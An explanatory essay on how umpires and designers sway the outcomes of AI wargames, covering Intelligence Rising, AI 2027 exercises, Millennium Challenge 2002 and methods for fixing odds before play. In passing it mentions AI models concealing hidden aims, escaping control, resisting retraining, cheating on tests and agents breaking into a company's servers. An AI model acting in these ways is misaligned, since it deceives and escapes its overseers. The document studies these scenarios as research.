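# Limiting umpire and designer influence over the outcomes of AI wargames

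## Who decides what happens in an AI wargame

A wargame is an exercise in which people play rival decision-makers whose decisions change the situation they face next. Armies have trained and planned with such games for two centuries. In an AI wargame, the players act for governments, companies or AI systems as AI advances. One person might play the president of the United States, another the head of a leading AI company, and another the AI. Many of these games are called tabletop exercises. Researchers and policy institutes use them to think through crises such as the theft of a powerful model or an attempt by an AI system to seize power.

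In chess, the rules determine what follows from a player's move. In a game about a land battle, an umpire can use weapon ranges and the record of past battles. There is no such record for AI crises. Smaller incidents have occurred, such as in July 2026, when AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) uses that incident as the setting for a test of umpiring methods. But no government has yet had to regain control from an AI system, and no rival powers have paused training together. Whoever rules on such events has to rely largely on their existing beliefs about AI risk, and those beliefs can influence the result. Game designers can limit that influence in several ways, including setting the odds before play and sharing the rulings among several people.

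The *umpire* is whoever rules on the outcome of players' actions, also called the adjudicator, facilitator, game master or white cell. The *designer* sets the scenario, roles, rules, starting conditions and any odds before play. A *ruling* is an umpire's decision about what an action causes. In AI wargames, the designer and umpire are often the same person.

### One turn, step by step

In a hypothetical game, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and an AI company from each country. The umpire opens a turn by saying that it is early 2028 and the American company has a model that does the work of its best engineers. The designer chose that starting point and which actors have players. The European Union has none, so the umpire decides what, if anything, it does this year. After the umpire's description, the teams negotiate for as long as the timetable allows.

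Each team then writes its orders without seeing the others'. The American company orders a pause in training and an audit of its model for hidden aims. The Chinese government orders its hackers to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The designer again chooses how many orders a team may give. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe a limit of two policy actions a turn as an "attention economy", in which a government that uses an order to guard against theft has one fewer for diplomacy.

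The umpire now has to interpret the orders and work out their effects. The order sheets don't settle whether "pause and audit" is one action or two, whether the hackers strike before the pause or during it, or whether a half-idle company guards its servers better or worse.

The next step is to set the audit's odds of success. In the exercise that Epstein studied, the player states a probability of success, with reasons for and against and the effects that success would have. The adjudicator turns this into a target, and a person or software rolls a twenty-sided die. The action succeeds if the roll, plus any modifier, reaches the target. Suppose the company claims a 70 per cent chance, which means a target of 7, since 14 of the 20 faces show 7 or more. The umpire thinks audits rarely catch a model that conceals its aims, and sets the target at 15, which leaves six faces, or 30 per cent. If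 the die shows 10, the audit fails, though it would have succeeded with the company's target. The same is true of every roll from 7 to 14, so on eight of the twenty faces the outcome depends on whose number the umpire uses.

The roll is the only event in the turn that nobody decides, and the umpire still has to interpret its result. A failed audit could mean that the inspectors found nothing and admitted they were unsure, or that they declared a dangerous model safe. The umpire picks one, and the choice greatly affects the next turn. The umpire also decides who learns of the result. If the hackers succeeded, for example, the umpire judges when the company notices, if it ever does.

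The last step is an account of the new situation, which Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) call a "world update" in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. It covers the results of the players' orders and other developments, such as changes in the markets and advances in AI. In one early game that Avin and colleagues ran in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In the closing account, set in 2035, unemployment was 17.1 per cent and China was about to found a small city on Mars. The facilitator had determined both the technological progress and the effects of the players' actions. Because players plan their next orders from such accounts, they have to treat a debatable ruling from one turn as fact in the next.

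### Free, rigid and semi-rigid rulings

Umpires differ in how much of a game's outcome they decide using their own judgement. Three standard terms, used in the U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook*, describe how much discretion an umpire has.

In *rigid adjudication*, the umpire takes rulings from written rules, tables or a computer model. The 2020 version of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, handles research this way. A team rolls one die for each unit of AI "talent" it has put on a project, and it cannot attempt an advanced technology before it has the earlier ones. The umpire's opinion of the project doesn't affect the result, but the designer's opinion does, because the designer set every threshold.

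*Free adjudication* leaves the ruling to the umpire's judgement and experience. When a government in Intelligence Rising tries to nationalise an AI company, no table determines whether the attempt succeeds, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed in how they handled such attempts.

In *semi-rigid adjudication*, the umpire starts from the rule but may depart from it, in what is called an *override*. For example, a table might give an audit a 40 per cent chance of finding an AI's hidden aim, and the umpire might raise that to 60 per cent because the company let outside inspectors examine the model's weights.

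The Naval War College also distinguishes closed adjudication, where the umpires confer without the players, from open adjudication, which is closer to a guided discussion and lets the players determine the results. Open adjudication takes some power from the umpire, but whoever leads the discussion still influences the outcome.

### How three games are run

Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form role-plays that began in 2017, and its makers wrote the first full set of rules at a workshop in Oxford in 2019. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. In an undated player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, these are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for hard, soft and cyber power and for its budget. In each half-hour round, it gives two policy orders in its own words, at least one of them public, and assigns its researchers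 to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances are needed for others. The game master resolves actions by rolling six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 is a success. The number of dice behind an order greatly affects its chances, since one die succeeds a third of the time and three dice succeed about 70 per cent of the time if a single success is enough.

A team wins by safely developing a transformative technology, or by keeping one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures. That last condition can depend on a single free ruling about how safe an advanced AI system is. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, facilitators also varied in their rulings on this.

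The game's makers added a "policy tree" in 2023, drawing on newer research into how to govern advanced AI. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the project page at the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place, lists five versions of the game for different audiences. In 2025 the usual session still had four teams and took four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

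The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, runs an exercise based on it. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with a dozen people, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and, for one man, the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI, whose values were decided by a dice roll. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI abilities rose at the pace of the forecast. The designers had therefore decided how fast AI would improve, perhaps the most disputed question in the field, before the game began.

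A 2026 session in Montréal, hosted by the city's community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, started its scenario in January 2028 and used half-hour turns, each standing for one to three months. The host's listing, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, gives the session three to four hours and calls the facilitator "Reality". Reality plays everyone who has no player, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. But Reality also decides which outcomes are uncertain, and an umpire who sees no need to roll has implicitly set the odds at 0 or 100 per cent.

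D. Scott Phoenix's game The Endgame has very few written rules. About 40 people play over three rounds, in teams that represent AI companies, governments, "Capital", "the Public" or the AI. Nobody keeps count of money, chips or staff. A company that wants to release a new model declares that it has done so, and China can declare a cyberattack in the same way. Players are limited by their sense of the role and, above all, by the game master's discretion. At a preview in Berkeley, the Public team launched a coup of sorts against the US government, and the game ended without anyone establishing whether it had worked. Some players were also unsure whether the AI team was an autonomous superintelligence or a group of people misusing hacked models. An umpire would probably struggle to rule consistently on that team's actions until the designer had settled the question. Phoenix, however, needed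 a game that AI executives could learn in minutes at a single conference, and did not plan to run it again.

Some newer exercises have published their instructions. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI 2027 exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025 and shared materials so that others can repeat it. Contrary Research has posted the order of play for a game of six rounds, each covering about six months, in which five teams each submit one to three secret actions per round and an AI game master decides and narrates the results. But an order of play doesn't specify how likely an action is to succeed. In the Warsaw game, an undercover investigation in China failed, though another umpire with the same materials could have let it succeed.

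### Teaching games and discovery games

How much this discretion matters depends on the game's purpose. The Naval War College separates educational games (*teaching games* here), which are run for what the players learn, from analytic games (*discovery games* here), which are run to give insight into a complex problem. It also runs games that give staff practice at a task. The Robot Insurgency exercise at RAND, an American research institute, is a discovery game, meant to help understand how the United States should respond to and prepare for AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to such a crisis.

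In a teaching game, the people who receive a slanted ruling are in the room and can object to it. Avin and colleagues end their sessions with a debrief in which the facilitator reveals hidden information and the players record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Slanted rulings can still do harm, because players may carry what they learned into their jobs. In at least 10 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and they presumably took their impressions back to work.

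Someone who reads about a discovery game afterwards may learn that it ended in war, but not which rulings led there. The players' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Their first orders are their own, although the designer framed the choice. From the second turn on, they are reacting to a situation that the umpire has partly created. If they escalate, that may show something about how people behave under pressure, or it may only reflect an earlier ruling that left them few other options.

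Games made for one purpose also get used for the other. The makers of Intelligence Rising describe it as primarily a teaching game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues also drew a list of recurring storylines from those 43 games, including that a race generally emerges between technology firms. Axios then reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. It may, but a rule that awards victory for a three-point lead gives players a reason to race whatever they think of racing. The same three people also ran all the games, and they acknowledge their biases as both designers and facilitators. The 43 games are therefore considerably weaker evidence than 43 independent observations would be.

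Sentient Futures was more guarded and stated that its outcomes were not meant as predictions. But one of the themes it listed was that every run had ended in escalation between the United States and China, and all those runs were based on one parent exercise. Newer games are also promoted for use beyond the classroom. At SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), speakers from Google DeepMind and a British government research agency helped present the game Science 2030 as a tool for governing AI.

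In American military practice, teaching games seem to have tighter rules than discovery games, even though more depends on the outcomes of discovery games. Teaching games are typically rigid, according to the US Army War College's journal War Room (2026), whereas the Naval War College often uses free adjudication because operational and strategic games depend so heavily on expert judgement.

A conclusion can rest on a small number of these rulings. Epstein counted the rulings behind the four published findings of the exercise about the Hugging Face break-in, and one finding rested on 15. When AI judges ruled on the same actions again, with the same die rolls, most of the judges changed how often that finding appeared.

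## How an umpire's or designer's views reach the result

A finding can still be useful if it changes with the umpire. Umpires are there to use judgement, and some know more than others. An umpire who knows how long it takes to copy a large model's weights over a slow connection will rule on a theft differently from one who has never thought about it, and that knowledge makes the game better.

Influence is *undue* when a result depends on a view that equally well-informed people would dispute, and the organisers present the result as evidence of something else. For example, the umpire who thought audits rarely catch a model that conceals its aims cut the company's chance from 70 per cent to 30. If the organisers ran ten such games and reported that audits mostly failed, readers would think the games had revealed something about audits, when the result came from the umpire's opinion and dice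 rolls. The same rulings would not mislead readers if the organisers said they had assumed audits usually fail, and then described how companies behaved under that assumption.

Many of the interesting rulings in AI games fall in a grey area between expertise and opinion. It helps to ask what evidence the umpire could show a sceptical colleague. For the theft, the umpire could show a file size and a connection speed, while the evidence for the audit would be some laboratory work on weaker models and a long extrapolation from it that other specialists might not accept.

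Rulings also vary for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs about AI. The same umpire may give an audit a 40 per cent chance of success before lunch and 55 per cent after it. This *noise* makes a single game less reliable. It has no consistent direction, so it tends to cancel out over many games, whereas a conviction about AI shifts rulings the same way every time.

Players also bring their own convictions to the game. Five of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The facilitators also noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. In one recurring storyline, an American election that moved power to the right could set back AI policy. This storyline may have come from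 the people who played the president, from the facilitators who ruled on the president's orders, or from a sound reading of American politics, and a count of how often it occurred is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

An umpire under pressure from above may also make a ruling they don't believe. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Stephen Downes-Martin (2014) describes how a game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor each try to change a game's design, sometimes during play. Downes-Martin, a research professor at the Naval War College, once watched a senior leader and an officer from the sponsor's staff force changes on a major game over its director's objections. Analysts could then no longer connect what they had learned before the changes with what they learned afterward. He adds that some sponsors arrive with the answer they want the game to support.

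Downes-Martin borrows a warning from research on scientific fraud. In nearly all cases, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. An AI wargame can easily have the first and last of these features even without a sponsor. His protections include funding that the sponsor doesn't control, directors with no career stake in the outcome, and a written record of who demanded any change in mid-game. These measures help against bullying but do little about an independent umpire who sincerely believes that audits fail.

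### Before, during and after play

An umpire's or designer's views can affect the outcome through choices made before play, rulings during it, and decisions afterwards about which results to report and how to describe them. *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), a study by the American naval research organisation CNA of how professional games go wrong, divides a game into ten elements. Organisers normally settle six of them before play: the objectives, scenario, database, models, rules and infrastructure. The players see the product of those choices but not the alternatives the designer rejected.

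A designer who thinks it very hard to give an AI system safe aims might write a scenario in which the leading model already has a hidden aim, players have five rounds before it can escape control, and one player represents all the world's safety researchers. The game will probably end badly even if the umpire is fair. A designer with the opposite outlook could start the game two years earlier with an honest model, and the same players might spend it negotiating over trade.

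An umpire's rulings also change what players try. If the umpire rules that two audits in a row fail, a sensible company stops ordering them and spends its orders on security. The organisers may later report that companies lost interest in audits by the third turn. That would be true, but the company was responding to the umpire's opinion of audits, which it had learned from the rulings. Players pick up subtler signals too. If the umpire lists difficulties when a team proposes a treaty but just nods at a cyberattack, teams will propose fewer treaties.

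After play, an analyst condenses several hours of events into a page of findings, and one who expects races will notice them. An agreement that lasts four turns and collapses in the fifth could be reported as evidence that cooperation fails, or that it is possible for most of the game. The analyst may also exclude a strange game as a faulty run, and is more likely to look for faults when the ending is unwelcome.

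### Are umpires players?

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argued that the usual methods of umpiring fail on novel problems for which there is little experience or data. His examples were information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict, and an AI takeover fits the description at least as well. He blamed organisers for assuming that umpires are impartial controllers when they are dominant players, and for designing games so that the players' decisions are the main output.

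An umpire has to rule from judgement where there is no historical record to consult. Some parts of an AI crisis do have precedents. States have stolen secrets, nationalised companies and inspected one another's weapons, and an umpire can draw on those histories when ruling on hacking, for example. They help much less with whether a model will resist retraining, or whether a government would bomb a data centre to stop a rival, and a game's ending often depends on rulings of that sort. Organisers could tell readers which rulings relied mostly on the umpire's judgement.

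The next premise is that an umpire who rules from judgement is a player, and the dominant one. Like a player's choices, an umpire's choices change the situation that other people face. Each team may give two orders a turn, but the umpire decides what all the orders bring about. The umpire doesn't need a motive to influence the outcome this way. An umpire has no side and cannot win, but an honest belief that audits fail lowers an audit's odds of success as much as a wish to see it fail.

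Players can protest, and a room full of specialists will not accept an absurd ruling. This keeps umpires within the range that players find plausible, which might be 30 to 70 per cent when an umpire sets the odds for an audit. The check is weaker when the players share the umpire's outlook. Intelligence Rising's makers recruited groups by word of mouth, and they acknowledge that their players clustered around circles interested in AI strategy and risk.

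Players' decisions depend on earlier rulings, but they can still be informative when those rulings are slanted. If an umpire rules that a company failed an audit, the company's reaction may still show what such people do after a failed audit. A finding about how people tend to respond to an event can therefore survive a slanted ruling, but a finding about how often something happens or how the game ends cannot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe "decision games", which have no rulings. Participants answer a series of questions about a situation, and their answers have no effect on what follows. The designer's views can still enter through the prompt, but no umpire decides what happens between one answer and the next.

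The last premise is that if organisers treat only the players' decisions as results, nobody examines the umpires' decisions, which did as much to produce the ending. The umpires are already acting as an expert panel, whether or not anyone examines their work. This answers a sponsor who might object that the whole purpose of a game is to watch people decide, and that studying the umpires would turn it into an expert panel with an audience.

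Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that results depend on the umpire, not that the results are wrong. A knowledgeable umpire may bring a game closer to the truth than any available rulebook could. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from the American defence information centre CSIAC, concludes that human umpires are still needed and calls for better tools to help them.

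### Intelligence Rising from the inside

The fullest account of these problems in an AI game comes from Intelligence Rising, largely because its makers have been candid. The three designers who ran all 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 also wrote, with a fourth author, the paper about their lessons. In it they acknowledge "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions."

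Some of the influence on the outcome came from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built the game so that companies race ahead, and leave states to deal with the consequences, unless governments act early. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games, and one of the paper's five messages for policymakers is that states and the public will constantly be catching up. That may well be right, and they also support it with the slow regulation of cars and social media. The games add a little evidence, since the rules let governments prevent this outcome by acting early and players seldom did enough.

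The choice of teams has a similar history. In the early free-form games, the designers tried other actors and found that those without advanced AI research, or direct authority over it, had little effect on the outcome. This finding supports leaving such actors out, but in a free-form game the facilitator largely decides how much an actor can achieve. A facilitator who doubted that the European Union could do much would have seen that doubt confirmed, and the later rules would have made it a permanent part of the game.

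The speed of AI progress was also a design choice. The facilitators report that it was often hard to accept what would follow if progress continued at the pace modelled in their game. Yet when a product brought a sudden advance to the public with little warning, they were emotionally unprepared, despite having rehearsed such advances for years. A critic could have called the game's pace alarmist in 2020, but that criticism would have been harder to make by 2024. Influence can be undue even when the assumption behind it turns out well. When the designers chose the pace, other informed people would have chosen differently, and nobody could yet show who was right.

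The three facilitators ruled differently on how safe advanced AI systems were. They compared notes between games and learned from one another, which probably made their rulings more alike. But this could not correct an error that all three shared, and they acknowledge that it made their reflections less independent.

An umpire's ruling can turn into a lesson drawn from the game. In most of the competitive endings the paper describes, humanity's survival came down to a dice roll, which the paper calls unacceptable. A roll was typically still necessary even when the teams had agreed to slow down until they could verify safety with very high confidence, and nobody had managed to cheat. Requiring the roll reflects a defensible view of how hard the technical problem is, but the people running the game, rather than the players, decided that a verified system could still fail. A facilitator who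 thought otherwise would have announced a good ending.

The fourth author, who had not run any of the games, collected the lessons by having each facilitator write a separate list before they grouped the answers. This kept one facilitator's recollections from influencing the others'. This method could not recover events that a facilitator had overlooked at the time, and fewer than half the games had written reports.

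The facilitators write that running the games significantly increased their concern about the consequences of a race, especially the danger of a war over AI. Part of that is ordinary learning, because they had watched many people under pressure resort to force. But they had also decided what those people's actions led to. If a facilitator's rulings make war in the games more likely, the resulting wars make the facilitator more worried, and that worry may affect later rulings. The facilitator would find it hard to tell this effect apart from ordinary learning.

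### How small differences add up

Two umpires who disagree only slightly about each ruling can still produce very different endings. Suppose a good ending needs five things to go right: the audit finds the hidden aim, the company admits it, the rival government believes the warning, the two sides agree to pause, and the repaired model turns out to be safe. A cautious umpire gives each step a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, and a more hopeful one gives each step 70 per cent. Both estimates would seem reasonable to the participants, but the good ending has about a 3 per cent chance under the first umpire and 17 per cent under the second.

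The chance of a good ending is the product of the chances at the five steps. For the cautious umpire, who puts each step at 0.5, it is about 3 per cent. At 0.6 a step it is 8 per cent, and at 0.7, the hopeful umpire's figure, it is 17 per cent. The hopeful umpire's chance is 1.4 times as high on each ruling but more than five times as high for the ending. Over 43 games, the cautious umpire would expect about one good ending and the hopeful umpire about seven. Even with players who behaved identically, the first might report that good outcomes almost never happen, and the second that they are uncommon but within reach.

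Random errors in the rulings distort the result much less than a consistent lean does, because errors in opposite directions largely offset each other, while a lean compounds with every step. If the five rulings scatter around 0.6, say at 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, their product is just over 7 per cent, close to the 8 per cent that a steady 0.6 gives.

How the designer combines the steps can affect the outcome more than the odds do. The table compares a game in which all five steps must succeed with one in which any one of the five is enough to avert disaster. The second case assumes that the attempts are independent.

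| Chance of each step | All five must succeed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 60% | 8% | 99% |
| 70% | 17% | more than 99% |

In the right-hand column, the umpires' disagreement hardly affects the ending. A smaller rule change also has a large effect, improving humanity's chances more than replacing the cautious umpire with the hopeful one would. If players may try each failed step once more at the same odds, a 50 per cent step becomes a 75 per cent step, and the cautious umpire's 3 per cent rises to 24 per cent.

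When several teams in Intelligence Rising reach the most advanced AI at once, each rolls separately for safety, and a single failure prevents a good ending. If each team had a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be 49 per cent with two teams and 34 per cent with three. A facilitator who lets one more team finish in the last round therefore lowers the chance of a good ending without changing any team's safety score.

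### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a controlled wargame result concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that U.S. Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002. It combined live troops with 42 linked computer simulations. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise used more than 13,500 personnel to assess a way of fighting called Rapid Decisive Operations. The scenario, set in 2007, put an American "Blue" force against the "Red" force of a rogue general in the Middle East. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red.

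Van Riper had reason to expect the game to be fair. After he complained about the claims made for a 2001 exercise, he was promised that the next one would be free and honest, according to a history in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, publicly described the game as "free play" and said Red could win, according to a 2024 article in The Spokesman-Review.

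Red struck first and defeated the American battle group within ten minutes, using commercial ships and other unconventional means, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents. What happened next is disputed. Van Riper gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report he completed on 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a press briefing that September, contains the organisers' account.

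A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The control group, which acted as umpire, ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that the group had decided the losses by working backwards from the ships Blue needed to continue.

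Kernan did not deny that Red had sunk the fleet, but he blamed the simulation. The live ships had to keep to training lanes near the coast, and the computer moved their simulated counterparts to match, so the fleet sat within sight of the shore when it would normally have stayed over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. If that is right, the sinking was poor evidence that a real fleet would have been sunk. Van Riper's report deals with one modelling fault, which had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer removed every hit by such missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. But that check doesn't address the fleet's position.

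Restoring the ships was reasonable, because thousands of troops were waiting to train, but the later interventions are harder to defend. Van Riper wrote that from 29 July the exercise director bypassed him as Red's commander and sent instructions straight to his chief of staff. The report reproduces some of the control staff's messages, which are stronger evidence than Van Riper's own estimates of the harm. In one message, the staff planned to have Red's air-defence radars switch on and absorb Blue's strikes, and to turn the radars off if that didn't work. On 5 August, after Blue found it could not gather enough force to take four islands, the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find Red's general in the simulation, so the staff scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

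The staff also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. The three reasons given may all be true, but none concerns whether the attack would have worked. On 29 July the exercise director told Van Riper that such an attack did not fit the character written for Red's general. On 1 August the reason given was that Blue's response would require a higher level of secrecy than the exercise allowed. Kernan later told reporters that the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not wait for contamination to clear.

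Kernan's main defence was that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. The command wanted to know whether a headquarters could gather intelligence, share it and plan a raid quickly. For that, the staff had to make the raid happen, and it mattered little whether Blue won. Kernan denied that the command had decided the result in advance, but the command accepted in its own post-mortem that the staff had scripted the end state and that this guaranteed Blue an operational victory.

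The defence works only for some findings. A game with a scripted enemy can still show whether officers like a new planning tool, but not that a new way of fighting defeats an enemy who adapts. A review by the Defense Science Board (2003), a Pentagon advisory committee, made a similar distinction, although it did not examine the game's design or execution. Its members were impressed by the new type of headquarters and the tools for working together, but doubted that the game had revealed much about "effects-based operations", the idea of combining military and other kinds of power to change an enemy's behaviour. Kernan, too, had said that this idea was not ready, which counts against the view that the command simply approved everything it had set out to test.

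Millennium Challenge is an imperfect parallel for an AI game because much of the trouble seems to have come from institutional pressure rather than an umpire's sincere belief. The organisers had a schedule to keep and their own concepts to promote. But an umpire who sincerely believed that small boats and missiles could not cripple a modern fleet would also have reduced the losses, and play would have continued from the same false position.

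The reporting of the results was also disputed. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects that the people who wrote the concepts also ran the analysis, and that the deputy commander then declared the concepts "validated", which led Van Riper to go public. The Defense Science Board found that the command's presentations failed to separate what had happened from interpretation and opinion. Its members could not tell how far the game had included attempts to keep American forces out of the region, one of the three main parts of Red's strategy. Outside readers could have learned this from Van Riper's report, but it was secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it.

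## Fixing the odds before play begins

During Millennium Challenge, the control staff could see how Blue was faring when they decided what Red's radars and troops would do. An umpire in an AI wargame can unintentionally do something similar by setting an audit's odds after learning which team needs the audit to succeed. A *precommitted table* removes that opportunity. It lists events and their probabilities, and the designer fixes it before play. It changes during play only by a procedure stated in advance.

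Tables also save time. One commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's reflections on The Endgame, had played both that game and an AI Futures wargame. The commenter wished for accurate responses to players' strategies instead of a game master's "quick ad-hoc calls".

Rolling dice against a table also prevents an umpire from always ruling for the most likely outcome, which would make the game too calm. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a forecaster who always writes down the most likely event makes the same mistake. If something drastic has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52 per cent.

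### Building the table

The designer first defines each event so that two readers would agree on whether it occurred. "The audit succeeds" is too loose, since one reader might count a report full of vague concerns as a success and another might not. A better row would be "By the end of the turn, the auditors tell the company's head in writing that the model has an aim its developers did not intend, and they name the aim." That row applies only if the model has such an aim. The table needs another row for the chance that auditors accuse a harmless model, because a company that has acted on two false alarms may ignore the third.

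Researchers who measure how AI systems behave face the same problem. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, tests whether models cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal and either falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Someone can check that against the written task without guessing what the model intended. A designer can test a row's wording by giving two outsiders a dozen borderline cases and rewriting the row wherever they disagree.

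A row should also define success and failure, or the umpire still has to decide what a failed audit meant. On a twenty-sided die, 1 to 5 might mean that the auditors find the hidden aim, 6 to 14 that they reach no conclusion, and 15 to 20 that they pass the model as safe. Professional Wargaming's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides by Tom Mouat of the British Defence Academy, makes similar distinctions, from a "culminating" success down to a disaster. Mouat also adds or subtracts a point for each listed advantage or handicap. An AI table could count two more numbers as a successful audit if outside inspectors may examine the model's weights.

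The designer then collects estimates from several experts who disagree with one another. They answer privately, because the first number spoken aloud tends to pull the others towards it. They use percentages rather than words because, as Mouat points out, no adjective means a 30 per cent chance to most people.

After pooling the answers, the designer rounds them to fit the die, dates the table and leaves a copy with someone outside the design team. During play, the umpire names the row, and then someone rolls the die where everyone can see it. An umpire who could pick the row after seeing the roll would have as much freedom over the outcome as with no table at all.

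Players will also try things that no row covers. Umpires at Global 14B, a large game at the Naval War College, received an average of 683 orders per move, according to the proceedings of a conference on umpiring, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022). An AI game with four teams has far fewer, but experts are invited partly for their unexpected ideas, so the designer shouldn't forbid unlisted actions. The rules might require the umpire to use the nearest row and, if none is close, to choose 25, 50 or 75 per cent before the roll, or they might let the players settle the odds by debate. The rules should also state when the umpire may override a row that plainly doesn't fit. The organisers can then report how many rulings came from the table. If only a third did, the table did little to limit the umpire.

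### Pooling six estimates

Suppose six experts estimate the chance that an audit catches a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend. They answer 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The *linear pool* is the ordinary average:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here it gives 185 / 6, or 31 per cent. The *log-odds pool* averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability:

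L = [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))] / n

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The same answer comes from multiplying the six odds together and taking the sixth root. An estimate of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the six odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.429, 1 and 2.333. Their sixth root is 0.337, which corresponds to a probability of 25 per cent. (To trust some experts more than others, a designer replaces the equal shares in either formula with weights that add up to one.)

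The two pools differ by a single face on a twenty-sided die, but the difference grows over a game. If a company orders three audits and each is a separate roll, all three miss the hidden aim 33 per cent of the time under the linear pool and 42 per cent under the log-odds pool. Because the choice of pooling rule affects the results, the designer should make it before seeing the estimates.

There are good reasons for either choice. The log-odds pool handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose a laboratory result persuades all six experts to double their odds. The log-odds pool gives 40 per cent whether the designer doubles each expert's odds before pooling or doubles the pooled odds afterwards. The linear pool gives 43 per cent with the first method and 47 with the second. But the log-odds pool also gives great influence to any expert who is nearly certain. If one expert answers zero, the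 pooled probability is zero, whatever the other five think.

| Panel | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| All six experts | 31% | 25% |
| Lowest estimate is 1% instead of 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Without the expert who said 70% | 23% | 19% |
| Without the expert who said 5% | 36% | 33% |

The choice of experts affects the odds more than the choice of pooling formula. Depending on which expert is left out, the linear pool ranges from 23 to 36 per cent, a wider gap than the one between the two pools. A designer who thinks audits are useless could therefore lower the estimate by leaving out the expert who is most optimistic about them, without altering anyone's numbers.

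### Asking experts in a structured way

Two established methods make such a panel harder to steer. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the first, often called the classical model. Experts start by answering test questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. The organiser scores them on how often the truth falls where they said it would and on how narrow their ranges are. Those scores set each expert's weight in a linear pool, and experts who score badly enough get no weight.

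*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested this on 33 professional studies. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 per cent of each study's test questions and checked the pooled answers against the rest. The weighted pools beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined accuracy with precision. They scored higher because their ranges were narrower, although those ranges were somewhat less reliable at containing the true answer.

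The IDEA protocol is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts study the question and answer privately, see one another's answers, discuss why they differ and what the question means, and then privately answer again. The organiser averages the second set of answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both.

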